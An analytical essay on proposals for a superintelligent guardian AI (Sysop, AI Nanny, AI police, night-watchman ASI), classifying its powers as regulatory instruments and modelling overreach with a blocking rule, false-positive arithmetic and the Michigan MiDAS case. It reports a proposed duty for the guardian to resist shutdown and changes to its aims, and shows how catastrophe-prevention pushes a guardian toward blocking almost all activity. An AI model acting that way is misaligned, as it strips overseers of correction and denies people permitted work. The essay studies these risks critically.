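# A superintelligent guardian's powers, analysed as six regulatory instruments

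## Proposals for an AI that guards humanity

Since about 2001, a handful of writers on artificial intelligence have proposed building one very capable AI system to prevent catastrophes. It would stop wars, engineered plagues and the construction of dangerous AI systems, and in most versions it would otherwise leave people to run their own affairs. The proposed systems have different names (Sysop, AI Nanny, night watchman), but "guardian" is a convenient word for all of them.

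Superintelligence, or ASI for "artificial superintelligence", means AI that is as good as or better than humans at nearly all tasks. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, many major AI companies openly aim to build them. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom imagined that the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security.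 Most guardian proposals try to specify this role in more detail. Bostrom also named the chief danger, which is that a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does.

### Why anyone wants a guardian

Bostrom later stated the worry most exactly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that an atomic bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, rather than several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and people would eventually have destroyed cities with such bombs.

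The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably spot and intercept illegal acts by individuals and small groups. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it.

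Easily made nuclear weapons are dangerous because of that residual of fanatics, but other black balls would not need them. A weapon that hugely favoured whoever struck first would tempt ordinary governments, and a profitable but polluting process would tempt millions of ordinary people to do a little damage each. Bostrom also includes bad luck, in which everyone agrees to use a technology that turns out to have a hidden danger.

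Stopping technology altogether would end nearly all invention, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe in its own right. Changing people's motives would help little against the easiest weapons, because a few remaining attackers may be enough. He guesses that halving their number might cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves two general remedies, preventive policing and strong global governance. Preventive policing would let states stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, with extremely high reliability, and would require close surveillance. Strong global governance would let the world hold states to agreements even when they have powerful reasons to defect. It would be unsafe to wait for clear signs of danger before building these systems, because they would take years to build and, in a bad case, the warning might be only hours or days.

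Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he leaves the final weighing of drawbacks and benefits to others. One drawback he mentions is that a world government could fall to a harmful ideology and never permit an alternative. His argument also doesn't specify who should hold the new powers, and one dominant superpower would satisfy it. Giving them to a machine is a further step, which two of the guardian proposals had suggested years before Bostrom's article appeared. The attraction is that a single agent able to catch a lone bioterrorist and face down an army would supply both remedies.

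### From the Sysop to an AI police force

The earliest and most ambitious of the four proposals comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which describes how one might build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Near the end, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the non-profit Singularity Institute, speculates that once such an AI far surpassed people, it would become a Sysop (short for system operator), a single underlying operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space.

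Yudkowsky argues for a Sysop by considering the alternative, a patchwork of independent communities, each with its own superintelligence. If attack is easier than defence, the patchwork lasts only until one aggressor appears, which he compares to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence is easier, the result may be worse, since a ruling class could shut itself behind impregnable walls and torture trillions of victims while nobody outside could intervene. A Sysop would remove both problems by controlling what matter can do. People could use their own matter however they liked, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with something like a computer's "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also offer each living person a choice between staying on Earth and uploading their mind to a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar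 System. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who creates a new person might have to provide a minimum of computing power, so that people do not copy themselves into poverty.

Yudkowsky did not want anyone to program the Sysop role into an AI. In a mailing-list message of March 2001, he replied to a critic who asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong over an eternity. He called the scenario a prediction, not part of what Friendliness means. A Friendly superintelligence would adopt the role if it judged the role best, and drop it if it judged otherwise. Only the Sysop's own judgement would therefore limit its power, so the scheme's safety depends entirely on the alignment of the underlying system.

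Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that nobody had any idea how to achieve alignment of that quality. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a more modest system that would delay the Singularity, the point at which runaway machine intelligence transforms the world, while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. The system would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

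Goertzel gives the nanny seven preprogrammed goals. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, and it must prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other work. It must avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew the results in advance. It must also stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals.

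The case for building it rests on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology worldwide and forestall the most dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier thing to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
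5. A permanent or very long-term constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

Goertzel treats the last premise as a value judgement and the others as likely but uncertain claims of fact. The first three anticipate much of Bostrom's argument. The fifth explains why the nanny has a fixed term, although Goertzel admits that 200 years is somewhat arbitrary and that people could relaunch the nanny if the hard problems were still unsolved. A year later, his journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) loosened the limit further by considering a nanny that might forestall the Singularity for ever.

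The plan depends most on its fourth premise, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon attacked in a 2012 survey of the debate over machine superintelligence. They argued that programming a safe nanny means solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a fully Friendly AI. If they are right, building a nanny first would gain no time, because anyone who knew enough to build it safely could nearly build a Friendly AI. Goertzel has a partial answer. He thinks the hardest problem is keeping goals stable while a system radically rewrites itself, which the nanny is forbidden to do. But this restriction does not make it easier to state the goals correctly in the first place, which is the other half of the difficulty. Goertzel concedes that this is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". Several of the seven goals depend on delicate judgements, such as what a majority would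 oppose if it knew. When he imagines somebody noticing a fatal flaw shortly after launch, his entire reply is "Oops." Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes guarding humanity with narrow AI, meaning systems that beat humans only in particular fields, such as code-breaking, strategic planning or sifting surveillance data. Turchin accepts that a superintelligent nanny would bring back every problem of control, and assumes that nobody will find a way to make self-improving superintelligence safe. The narrow systems would have the same task as a superintelligent guardian without being superintelligent.

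The plan has two steps. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably American or Chinese, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. It might learn where all the enemy's nuclear weapons are and how to disable them, or plant cyberweapons in the systems that control them. Turchin thinks such a lead might last no more than a year, so the superpower would have to use it quickly, perhaps with a credible demonstration to make rivals submit to inspection. The second step is a global "AI police", which would predict what dangerous people are about to do and stop them, and above all would prevent anyone from building an unauthorised general AI. Turchin describes the solution as "dangerous but realistic". It avoids the alignment problem by leaving humans in command, so the outcome depends on who those humans are. Turchin lists corruption and a mafia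 state among the dangers.

### The night watchman

The newest proposal starts from the opposite assumption, that people have basically solved alignment and the world is still frightening. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post by an alignment researcher, came out of a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought's own paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describes dangers that might remain, such as a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, or new weapons like drone swarms. The post's scenario is a race between the United States and China, with perhaps a year or two between AI that still leaves most important decisions to humans and full superintelligence. The night watchman would be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race. According to the post, Eric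 Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

The name comes from political theory. A night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, is the smallest government that can keep the peace. It only protects people from violations of their rights, such as violence and theft, and preserves its own monopoly on force, for example by dismantling militias that might stop it from protecting people. The night-watchman post applies this idea to geopolitics. While Nozick's state protects individuals from crimes such as robbery, the ASI would leave one-off murders and small disputes to national governments and deal with invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism.

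The post assigns it these duties:

- **Keeping the peace.** If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia that the attempt would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. The author accepts that the great powers may demand exceptions, perhaps over Taiwan.
- **Watching.** It would observe the world in enough detail to do its work, and as unintrusively as it can.
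- **Preventing rival ASIs.** It would either stop the training runs that might produce them or audit the resulting systems. In return it must keep improving itself, so that the level of AI it can safely allow to others keeps rising.
- **Preserving itself.** It would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed when it was created.
- **Preventing premature claims to space.** The author imagines a treaty of 1700 that gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth in exchange for its parts of Canada. Nobody should honour such a bargain today, and for the same reason the night watchman should stop any country that sends out probes to settle a slice of the universe it has bought too early.
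- **Preventing other lock-in.** Lock-in is an arrangement that becomes practically impossible to reverse. The author's example is authoritarian rule that AI enforces.
- **Preventing underhanded negotiation.** It would stop one country from extorting a deal from another.

A consensus of the major powers could amend these duties or retire the night watchman. This is a stronger check than either the Sysop or the nanny has, provided the system complies.

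Readers of the post doubted that the list was as modest as its title. One pointed out that war is currently the last resort behind every negotiation, so a ban on war changes what each side can expect if talks fail. For territory on Earth, the fallback might be existing property rights, but unclaimed space has none, so the treaty's drafters would have to settle in advance the questions they hoped to postpone. Another reader complained that the post "smuggles in" ideas well beyond a night watchman, and singled out the rules on space and on negotiating tactics. The complaint is fair, because deciding when a galaxy becomes available for ownership, however sensible the decision, goes beyond what a minimal state does, such as stopping an invasion.

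A guardian could do even its core task with quite different powers. One of the hypothetical safety systems in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is also meant to prevent catastrophic conflict. It helps to monitor states, corporations and AI systems, predicts dangerous clashes between them, and warns humans who have legitimate means of defusing them, but it does not destroy weapons or forbid anything.

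The guardian proposals seldom separate powers in this way. Yudkowsky's Sysop blocks assaults and also hands out shares of the Solar System. Goertzel's nanny suppresses dangerous inventions and cures diseases. Turchin's police watch everyone to stop a few people. The night watchman threatens armies, inspects other people's AI systems and rules on claims to the stars. The post that proposes it does consider splitting this work among several systems, but still presents it all as the single job of keeping the peace. Yet someone could want an ASI to stop a pandemic but not to decide who owns what.

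## Six instruments and how they differ

Lawyers already have a vocabulary for separating a bundle of powers into its parts. Much of it comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who noticed that people use the word "right" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) sets out Hohfeld's scheme, which is widely accepted, though scholars dispute its details. Combinations of the scheme's four basic elements can describe how a ban, a licence or a title deed affects the people it covers.

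### Hohfeld's relations

An employment contract gives an employee a claim to wages and the employer a duty to pay them. One person has a claim that another do something exactly when the other owes them a duty to do it, so the claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each person's side. Some claims hold against everybody. A child's claim against abuse, for example, puts a duty on every other person, whether or not they have agreed to it.

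A privilege is the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a privilege to pick it up, because they have no duty to leave it where it is. A privilege is weaker than a claim, because if another walker gets to the shell first, nobody has wronged the slower one.

A power is the ability to change these relations, one's own or somebody else's. When a ship's captain orders a sailor to scrub the deck, the sailor acquires a duty. When a homeowner invites a neighbour in, the neighbour loses the duty to stay out. Power in this sense differs from strength. A burglar who can break into a house still can't sell it, because nothing the burglar does will transfer the owner's claims to a buyer.

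An immunity is the absence of somebody else's power. Under the Constitution, the US Congress cannot oblige citizens to kneel before a cross every day, so citizens have an immunity against Congress on that point.

Claims, duties and privileges determine what people may do now, while powers and immunities determine who can change the rules later. Suppose one guardian enforces a fixed list of duties from a treaty, and another can also add to the list. They might stop the same people this year, but the second has far more authority.

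### The six instruments

A ban is a general duty not to do something, with no procedure for getting permission. For example, no one on board an airliner may smoke, and the crew cannot exempt a passenger who asks.

Licensing starts from the same kind of duty, but an authority has the power to lift it for particular applicants before they act. For example, nobody may drive on public roads until an authority issues them a licence, which gives them a privilege that unlicensed people lack. The authority usually also has powers to attach conditions to the licence or take it away.

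A police officer who stops a mugging protects rights by enforcing the victim's existing claim against assault. When a guardian protects rights, people's claims must also hold against the guardian itself. This requires an immunity that prevents the guardian from removing those claims. Otherwise, it could respect every right people had at any given time while gradually taking rights away.

A property regime is more elaborate, because it gives people bundles of relations. The owner of a computer has a privilege to use it and a claim that others leave it alone. The owner also has powers to lend, sell or abandon it, and an immunity that stops anyone else from doing so on the owner's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a right to a molecule made of atoms. The regime determines who holds these bundles, how they pass from one person to another, and what happens to things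 that nobody owns.

Mandated disclosure requires someone to reveal specified information without restricting the underlying act. A food company has to print the calories on the packet, but it can put as much sugar in the product as it likes.

An advisory warning works only by changing what people believe. It changes no legal relation. A fisherman has the same privilege to put to sea after a forecaster warns of a storm as he had before.

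### Near neighbours

Regulators tend to treat the boundaries between their tools as blurred. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines on economic analysis, EPA (2021), describe its policy approaches as conceptually distinct but also "an overlapping continuum". Designers can combine the approaches, or adjust one until it has much the same costs and benefits as another, so their effects overlap. The approaches are easier to separate by legal form, because one can ask whether somebody has a duty and who, if anyone, can lift it.

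This question separates a ban with exceptions from a licence. A park might exclude all vehicles except ambulances. The exception is part of the rule, so an ambulance driver doesn't have to apply to anyone. Under a licensing scheme, an official decides whether this driver may enter on this occasion. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of 36 forms of regulation. A permit allows something otherwise prohibited, whereas under a prohibition the regulator will not issue a permit in any circumstances. Its example of a prohibition is the pesticide DDT, which the EPA outlawed in 1972. Even with the possible exception for Taiwan, a night-watchman treaty's rule against invasions would still be a ban, because the signatories would have written the exception in beforehand. If the night watchman could approve invasions one at a time, it would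 be licensing them.

Licensing also closely resembles a duty to give notice. American law requires the makers of certain chemicals to notify the EPA at least 90 days before they start production, while the makers of certain medical devices must wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Notice is a form of disclosure, since the company needs nobody's consent. But if the agency can block the product during the waiting period, notice is really a licence that the agency grants by staying silent.

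Property differs from other rights mainly in the powers it gives its holder. A landowner can sell a field to a stranger, who then decides who may use it. A boxer can waive the claim against being punched for the length of a fight, but can't sell that claim to a stranger, who would then decide who may punch the boxer. Some licences come close to property. An American licence to broadcast on a particular radio frequency, for example, keeps other stations off that frequency. If the holders can also trade their licences freely, the regulator has created something very like a market in land.

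A skull and crossbones on a tin of poison is mandated disclosure if the law requires the manufacturer to print it, even though it may look like an advisory warning. A guardian gives an advisory warning only when it issues the warning itself and obliges nobody to do anything.

### Sorting the guardians' tasks

The table below applies these definitions to the duties in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* and to the seven goals that Goertzel gives the AI Nanny. "None" means a task matches none of the six instruments.

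| Guardian | Task | Instrument | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night watchman | Stop invasions | Ban | A treaty may contain exceptions |
| Night watchman | Stop genocide | Rights protection | The attacker may be the victims' own government |
| Night watchman | Stop large-scale bioterrorism | Ban | Needs much closer monitoring than invasions do |
| Night watchman | Watch the world | None | A means of enforcing the other duties, which weakens people's claims to privacy |
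| Night watchman | Prevent rival ASIs | Ban, licensing or mandated disclosure | Depends on what follows an audit |
| Night watchman | Improve itself | None | A duty on the guardian |
| Night watchman | Resist shutdown and changes to its aims | Ban | The major powers can still amend or retire it |
| Night watchman | Stop premature claims to space | Property regime and ban | Refusing ownership and stopping travel are separate acts |
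| Night watchman | Prevent other lock-in | Partly rights protection | Also limits what governments can make permanent |
| Night watchman | Stop underhanded negotiation | Ban | May forbid threats to do something lawful |
| AI Nanny | Prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | Ban | Grows with the list of other goals |
| AI Nanny | Help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | None | Direct provision |
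| AI Nanny | Keep its original goals | None | A limit on the guardian |
| AI Nanny | Avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence | None | A limit on the guardian |
| AI Nanny | Hand over control within 200 years | None | A limit on the guardian |
| AI Nanny | Avoid acts that a strong majority would oppose | None | A limit on the guardian that protects majorities, not individuals |
| AI Nanny | Stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals | None | A limit on the guardian |

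Only one of the nanny's seven goals regulates people. Five bind the nanny itself, so they resemble what the GW Regulatory Studies Center calls administrative regulations, the procedural rules that only government agencies have to obey. The remaining goal is to provide a public service. Nearly all of the nanny's authority over human conduct therefore comes from a ban on any technology that would interfere with its other work. That work includes ending disease and the scarcity of housing and computers, so the ban could cover many technologies.

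The night watchman has a wider range of tasks, but it too relies mostly on bans. It uses licensing only if its audits of other AI systems count as licensing. Neither proposal, in its basic form, includes warnings that aren't backed by force. There may be good reasons for this, since someone determined to release a plague will ignore advice. But the proposals give no argument that milder instruments would fail.

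### Three hard cases

The night watchman could deal with rival ASIs by stopping their training runs, which is a ban, or by auditing them. The night-watchman post suggests that an audit might include close oversight of the training. An audit is mandated disclosure if the developer only has to open the system to inspection and may carry on whatever the result, but it is a licence if the system has to pass before the developer can use it. The audit's purpose strongly suggests a licence, because a guardian that found a hostile superintelligence and left it running would have failed at its central task. The licence would be unusually discretionary, because the test is whether the new system would do anything the night watchman objects to, and the night watchman decides that for itself.

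The rule on space is harder to sort because it combines two instruments. Suppose Singapore buys a large part of the reachable universe from other countries, to adapt one of the post's examples. Calling the deal illegitimate applies a rule of property. In Hohfeld's terms, it means the countries have no power to make the sale, so Singapore gains no claim and nobody else gains a duty to keep out. Singapore could still have a privilege to send probes, as a walker has a privilege to pick up shells, so the night watchman needs a separate ban to stop them. The post proposes to "unlock" parts of space for ownership over time but doesn't work out how.

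One commenter thought the whole rule unnecessary, because later generations would ignore an absurd claim. The Treaty of Tordesillas, for example, divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal, and the rest of the world took almost no notice. This is a good argument against worrying about claims that exist only on paper, but it is less persuasive about probes, since a country that had already settled a region could be hard to remove whatever anyone thought of its claim. If so, the ban on early settlement matters more than the property rule.

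The last case is the night watchman's message to Russia before an invasion of Poland: "You won't succeed, because I'm way more powerful than you." This message is a step in enforcing a ban. Taken alone, it also fits the definition of an advisory warning, because it is a prediction and creates no new duty; Russia already had a duty not to invade. We can distinguish the two by asking whether the bad outcome would still follow if the speaker did nothing. A bridge with a cracked beam may collapse whether or not an engineer has warned anybody, so the engineer's statement is advice. Russia, however, would be defeated because the night watchman destroyed its weapons.

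The post also considers a weaker system that keeps the peace through diplomacy because countries won't give it the resources to shoot down missiles. Such a system might tell Russia that Polish defences are stronger than Russian generals believe. That would be an advisory warning, which Russia could test at its own risk.

### What the list leaves out

Standard classifications of regulation divide the field differently, so they help check whether the six instruments miss anything important. Ogus's *Regulation* (1994), a study of the legal forms of regulation and their economics, has chapters on information regulation, standards, prior approval, economic instruments and private regulation. Most have counterparts among the six. Prior approval is licensing, information regulation is largely mandated disclosure, and private regulation covers alienable and inalienable rights, which correspond roughly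 to property and the protection of persons. Advisory warnings have no obvious place in Ogus's scheme, but they fit a broader ordinary sense of "regulation" in Baldwin, Cave and Lodge's *Understanding Regulation* (2011), which includes any deliberate attempt by the state to influence behaviour, including through taxes, contracts and the supply of information.

Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, also list six types, but only mandated disclosure appears on both lists. They focus mainly on how much freedom a regulated firm keeps. A means-based standard specifies which filter a factory must install, whereas a performance standard limits its emissions and lets it choose the method. Management-based regulation requires the firm to write a plan for its own hazards. The other two types are market-based mechanisms, such as taxes and tradable permits,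 and voluntary programmes.

A limit on emissions fits easily among the six instruments as a ban on emitting more. A duty to install a filter is harder to place, because disclosure is the only one of the six that requires people to do something. The duty can be restated as a ban on running the factory without a filter, or as a condition of the factory's licence. This changes little legally, but it hides how detailed a guardian's instructions might become, since a ban on unsafe laboratories could include a thousand pages on how to run a safe one.

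Four other omissions matter more:

- **Taxes.** A tax leaves an act permitted and makes it dearer. That is little use against Bostrom's fanatics, who would pay any price, but it suits his other case, in which millions of people each do slight damage for profit. The six instruments offer only blunt answers there. Leaving out taxes also leaves out bonds, which are sums that a company sets aside in proportion to the risk it creates.
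- **Liability.** An overview of the economics of regulation on FindLaw treats taxes, regulation and liability as alternative answers to pollution and accidents. Liability creates a duty to pay for harm after it happens, and no court could collect after an extinction. For a laboratory leak that people survive, though, liability might do much of the work of a licence with less intrusion. Insurance belongs with it, and Dernbach (2023), who sorts legal tools for cutting carbon emissions into twelve types, counts insurance as an instrument in its own right.
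- **Adjudication.** Somebody has to decide what counts as an invasion or a rival ASI. The night-watchman post suggests a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI help. Alternatively, the ASI itself could simulate a panel and follow its verdict, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength.
- **Direct provision.** A guardian that cures diseases or supplies food need not forbid anything. It could still gain a great deal of influence, because people who depend on it for medicine may hesitate to cross it.

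Leaving out adjudication weakens the analysis most, because someone has to interpret each of the six instruments. A guardian that decides for itself what "comparably powerful" means can widen a ban on comparably powerful AI systems without acquiring a new instrument. Any comparison of the six has to assume that someone is interpreting the rules honestly, or else treat interpretation as a separate danger. Leaving out direct provision simply means that the comparison covers only part of what the AI Nanny would do, and perhaps the part its beneficiaries would notice least.

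### The argument for separating the powers

The reason to sort a guardian's powers at all is that people might then accept some and refuse others. The argument has four premises:

1. A guardian's powers are not equally dangerous.
2. The instruments differ in how much overreach they invite (roughly, interference with harmless conduct or with matters outside the mandate) and in how well people can verify their use.
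3. These differences persist when the holder is superintelligent.
4. A mandate can grant some instruments and withhold others.

If all four are true, anyone who proposes a guardian should have to justify each instrument separately, and a good case for one doesn't justify the others. The argument doesn't show that anyone should build a guardian, or which instruments it should have.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Governments can ignore a guardian that can only give warnings if it is wrong about a new virus, but if a guardian that can destroy a country's weapons is wrong about an invasion, the country has lost its weapons. However, the danger might come from the subject of a power rather than the instrument. One commenter on the night-watchman post, who had independently thought of a "Guardian AI", would limit it by subject, to dangerous AI and self-replicating weapons such as engineered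 viruses, and expected general peacekeeping to be much harder. A ban on releasing smallpox is also far less alarming than a duty to disclose all private letters, even though disclosure is usually the gentler instrument. Testing the second premise therefore requires comparing different instruments applied to the same activity.

Ordinary government supplies some evidence for the fourth premise. American rules on chemicals and medical devices give one agency notice of certain products and another a veto over others. The night-watchman post also discusses dividing its guardian, though in different ways. Separate systems might handle biological threats, unsafe AI and negotiations between countries. In another version, one system would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would act. However, a human agency that exceeds its mandate faces courts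 and a legislature at least as capable as itself, and a guardian might not.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, since people may treat a warning from a far more capable agent as an order. If the premise is false, the choice of instruments hardly matters, and people would have to accept or reject a guardian as a whole.

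## Measuring overreach and verifiability

Whether a ban invites more overreach than a licence depends on whether overreach is measured by the number of errors or by their size. Few people would prefer a guardian that wrongly destroys one country's air force to one that wrongly delays a million parcels by an hour, even though the second makes a million times as many mistakes. Anyone comparing the six instruments therefore has to assess the number and size of errors separately, and also ask who could find out about them.

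### The four parts of overreach

Breadth is the amount of harmless conduct that a rule restricts. A ban on releasing smallpox restricts almost none, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to release it. A ban on all work with dangerous viruses also stops the people who make vaccines.

The severity of the guardian's error is how much an innocent person loses because of it. A researcher loses very little if the guardian delays a shipment by a day, but may lose a career if it demolishes their laboratory.

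Errors also differ in how hard they are to undo, and an error that nobody notices will never be undone. A guardian can return a computer it wrongly confiscated, but lifting a ten-year ban on studying a disease would not recover the lost years of research.

The last part is scope drift, the gradual growth of a mandate beyond what people first granted, for instance through new interpretations of an old word. Drift can happen without any identifiable mistake, since each step may be allowed under the rules as changed by the previous step.

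Multiplying an instrument's breadth by its cost gives a rough estimate of the harm it does to innocent people in a year. Reversibility determines how long that harm lasts, and drift determines whether this year's estimate is useful for predicting the next decade's.

### The blocking rule

Suppose a guardian must either allow an act or block it. With probability *p* the act is catastrophic and causes a loss *L*. Otherwise it is harmless and brings a benefit *B*. Blocking brings neither the loss nor the benefit, so its value is zero. The expected value of allowing the act is

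(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

Blocking pays when this is negative, which means when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the possible loss equals the benefit, the guardian should block acts that are more likely than not to be catastrophic. If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, it should block any act with more than about a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory orders DNA worth $10,000 to its research, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The threshold then falls to one in ten billion, and hardly any DNA order could be shown to be that safe.

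As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero, so the aim of preventing catastrophe pushes a guardian towards blocking almost everything. This is true even if the guardian isn't hostile, understands its instructions and estimates probabilities accurately. A guardian whose only goal is to prevent catastrophes places no value on *B*, so its threshold is exactly zero. Carrigan and Harrington make the same point about ordinary regulators, observing that the only sure way to eliminate a risk is to eliminate the activity that creates it.

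A guardian could inspect an order before deciding whether to block it, which would reduce the loss from each error. But if an inspection costs $10 and reliably finds the dangerous orders, it beats simply allowing the act whenever *pL* exceeds $10, which here means whenever *p* exceeds one in ten trillion. The same arithmetic that leads a guardian to block too much would therefore lead it to inspect nearly everything.

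A better objection is that the rule applies to each act separately. Blocking one DNA order costs $10,000, but a guardian that blocks every such order ends a large part of biology. Enough small losses add up to a catastrophe, as Bostrom accepted when he counted an end to nearly all invention as one.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have faced a version of this problem since the 1970s, under the name of the precautionary principle. Carrigan and Harrington compare it to "better safe than sorry" and describe versions that range from building a margin of safety into decisions to stopping an activity over even a small amount of doubt. *Paralyzing Principle*, a short Cato Institute article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The strong version reverses the burden of proof, so whoever wants to do something must show that it is safe, even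 where the threatened damage is neither serious nor irreversible.

A guardian that follows the blocking rule combines the two versions. It considers only very serious harm, but because that harm is so large, it imposes the strong version's burden of proof.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. For example, a ban on experiments with dangerous viruses might prevent a laboratory leak, but also the discovery of a vaccine against the next natural pandemic.

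It is easy to add Sunstein's point to the blocking rule. Let *q* be the probability that blocking the act leads to an equally large catastrophe. Blocking now has an expected cost of *qL*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

As *L* grows, this approaches *q* rather than zero. A guardian should then block an act only if allowing it is more dangerous than blocking it, which is a much more sensible rule.

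A guardian may, however, have no reason to count *q*. Suppose its mandate covers engineered plagues but not natural ones. A vaccine that nobody invented is then outside its responsibilities, and it will apply the original rule with a threshold near zero. A narrow mandate, which people generally want as a safeguard against overreach, limits which subjects the guardian may touch but can make overreach worse within those subjects.

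The humans who write the mandate may make the same mistake. Carrigan and Harrington list several biases, taken from Sunstein, that distort how people judge risks. People tend to think nature is benevolent and that dangers come mainly from human activity. They also focus on an outcome and neglect its probability, or on one part of a system and neglect the rest. Someone with these biases will notice the laboratory leak but overlook the missing vaccine.

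### Eighty plotters in eight billion

The blocking rule assumes that the guardian knows *p*. In practice it would have to infer *p* from evidence about particular people, which is hard because mass murderers are so rare.

Suppose that 80 of the world's 8 billion people are planning to release an engineered plague, and that the guardian flags 99 per cent of the plotters and one in a million innocent people. It will then flag about 79 plotters and about 8,000 innocent people, so a flagged person has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. The chance is this low, despite the small error rates, because innocent people outnumber plotters by a hundred million to one.

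A one per cent chance that someone on the list is a plotter is still far above the guardian's threshold for blocking a plague, so by its own calculation it should stop everyone on the list. This might be tolerable if stopping someone means a polite visit and a check of their freezer, but if it means prison, the guardian imprisons about a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

The example understates the problem in two ways. It describes a single scan, but a daily scan with fresh errors each time would flag nearly 3 million innocent people in a year. The guardian would also need better than 99 per cent detection. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each of the 80 plotters, there is about a 55 per cent chance that it misses at least one, and one may be enough to release a plague. It would therefore have a reason to accept weaker evidence to catch the last plotter, which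 would flag many more innocent people.

A superintelligence might do better than one false flag in a million, but for half the people on its list to be guilty, it would need to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a hundred million. Whether this is possible depends partly on the evidence. If a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist order the same materials and read the same papers, even a superintelligence could not tell them apart from those records alone. The guardian would have to collect more information, perhaps by watching people at home, so greater accuracy would reduce innocent people's privacy.

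### Forty thousand fraud cases in Michigan

Large-scale automated enforcement already has a record, and some of it is very bad. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had cheated on their unemployment benefits. The state's unemployment agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

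In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked, largely as the plaintiffs had described it. The system took a person's earnings for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Somebody who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $400 in each of 13 weeks, including the nine for which they had truthfully reported no earnings. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, without explaining what they were suspected of. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

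The state later reviewed 62,784 of these findings, all from cases in which nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then a human investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

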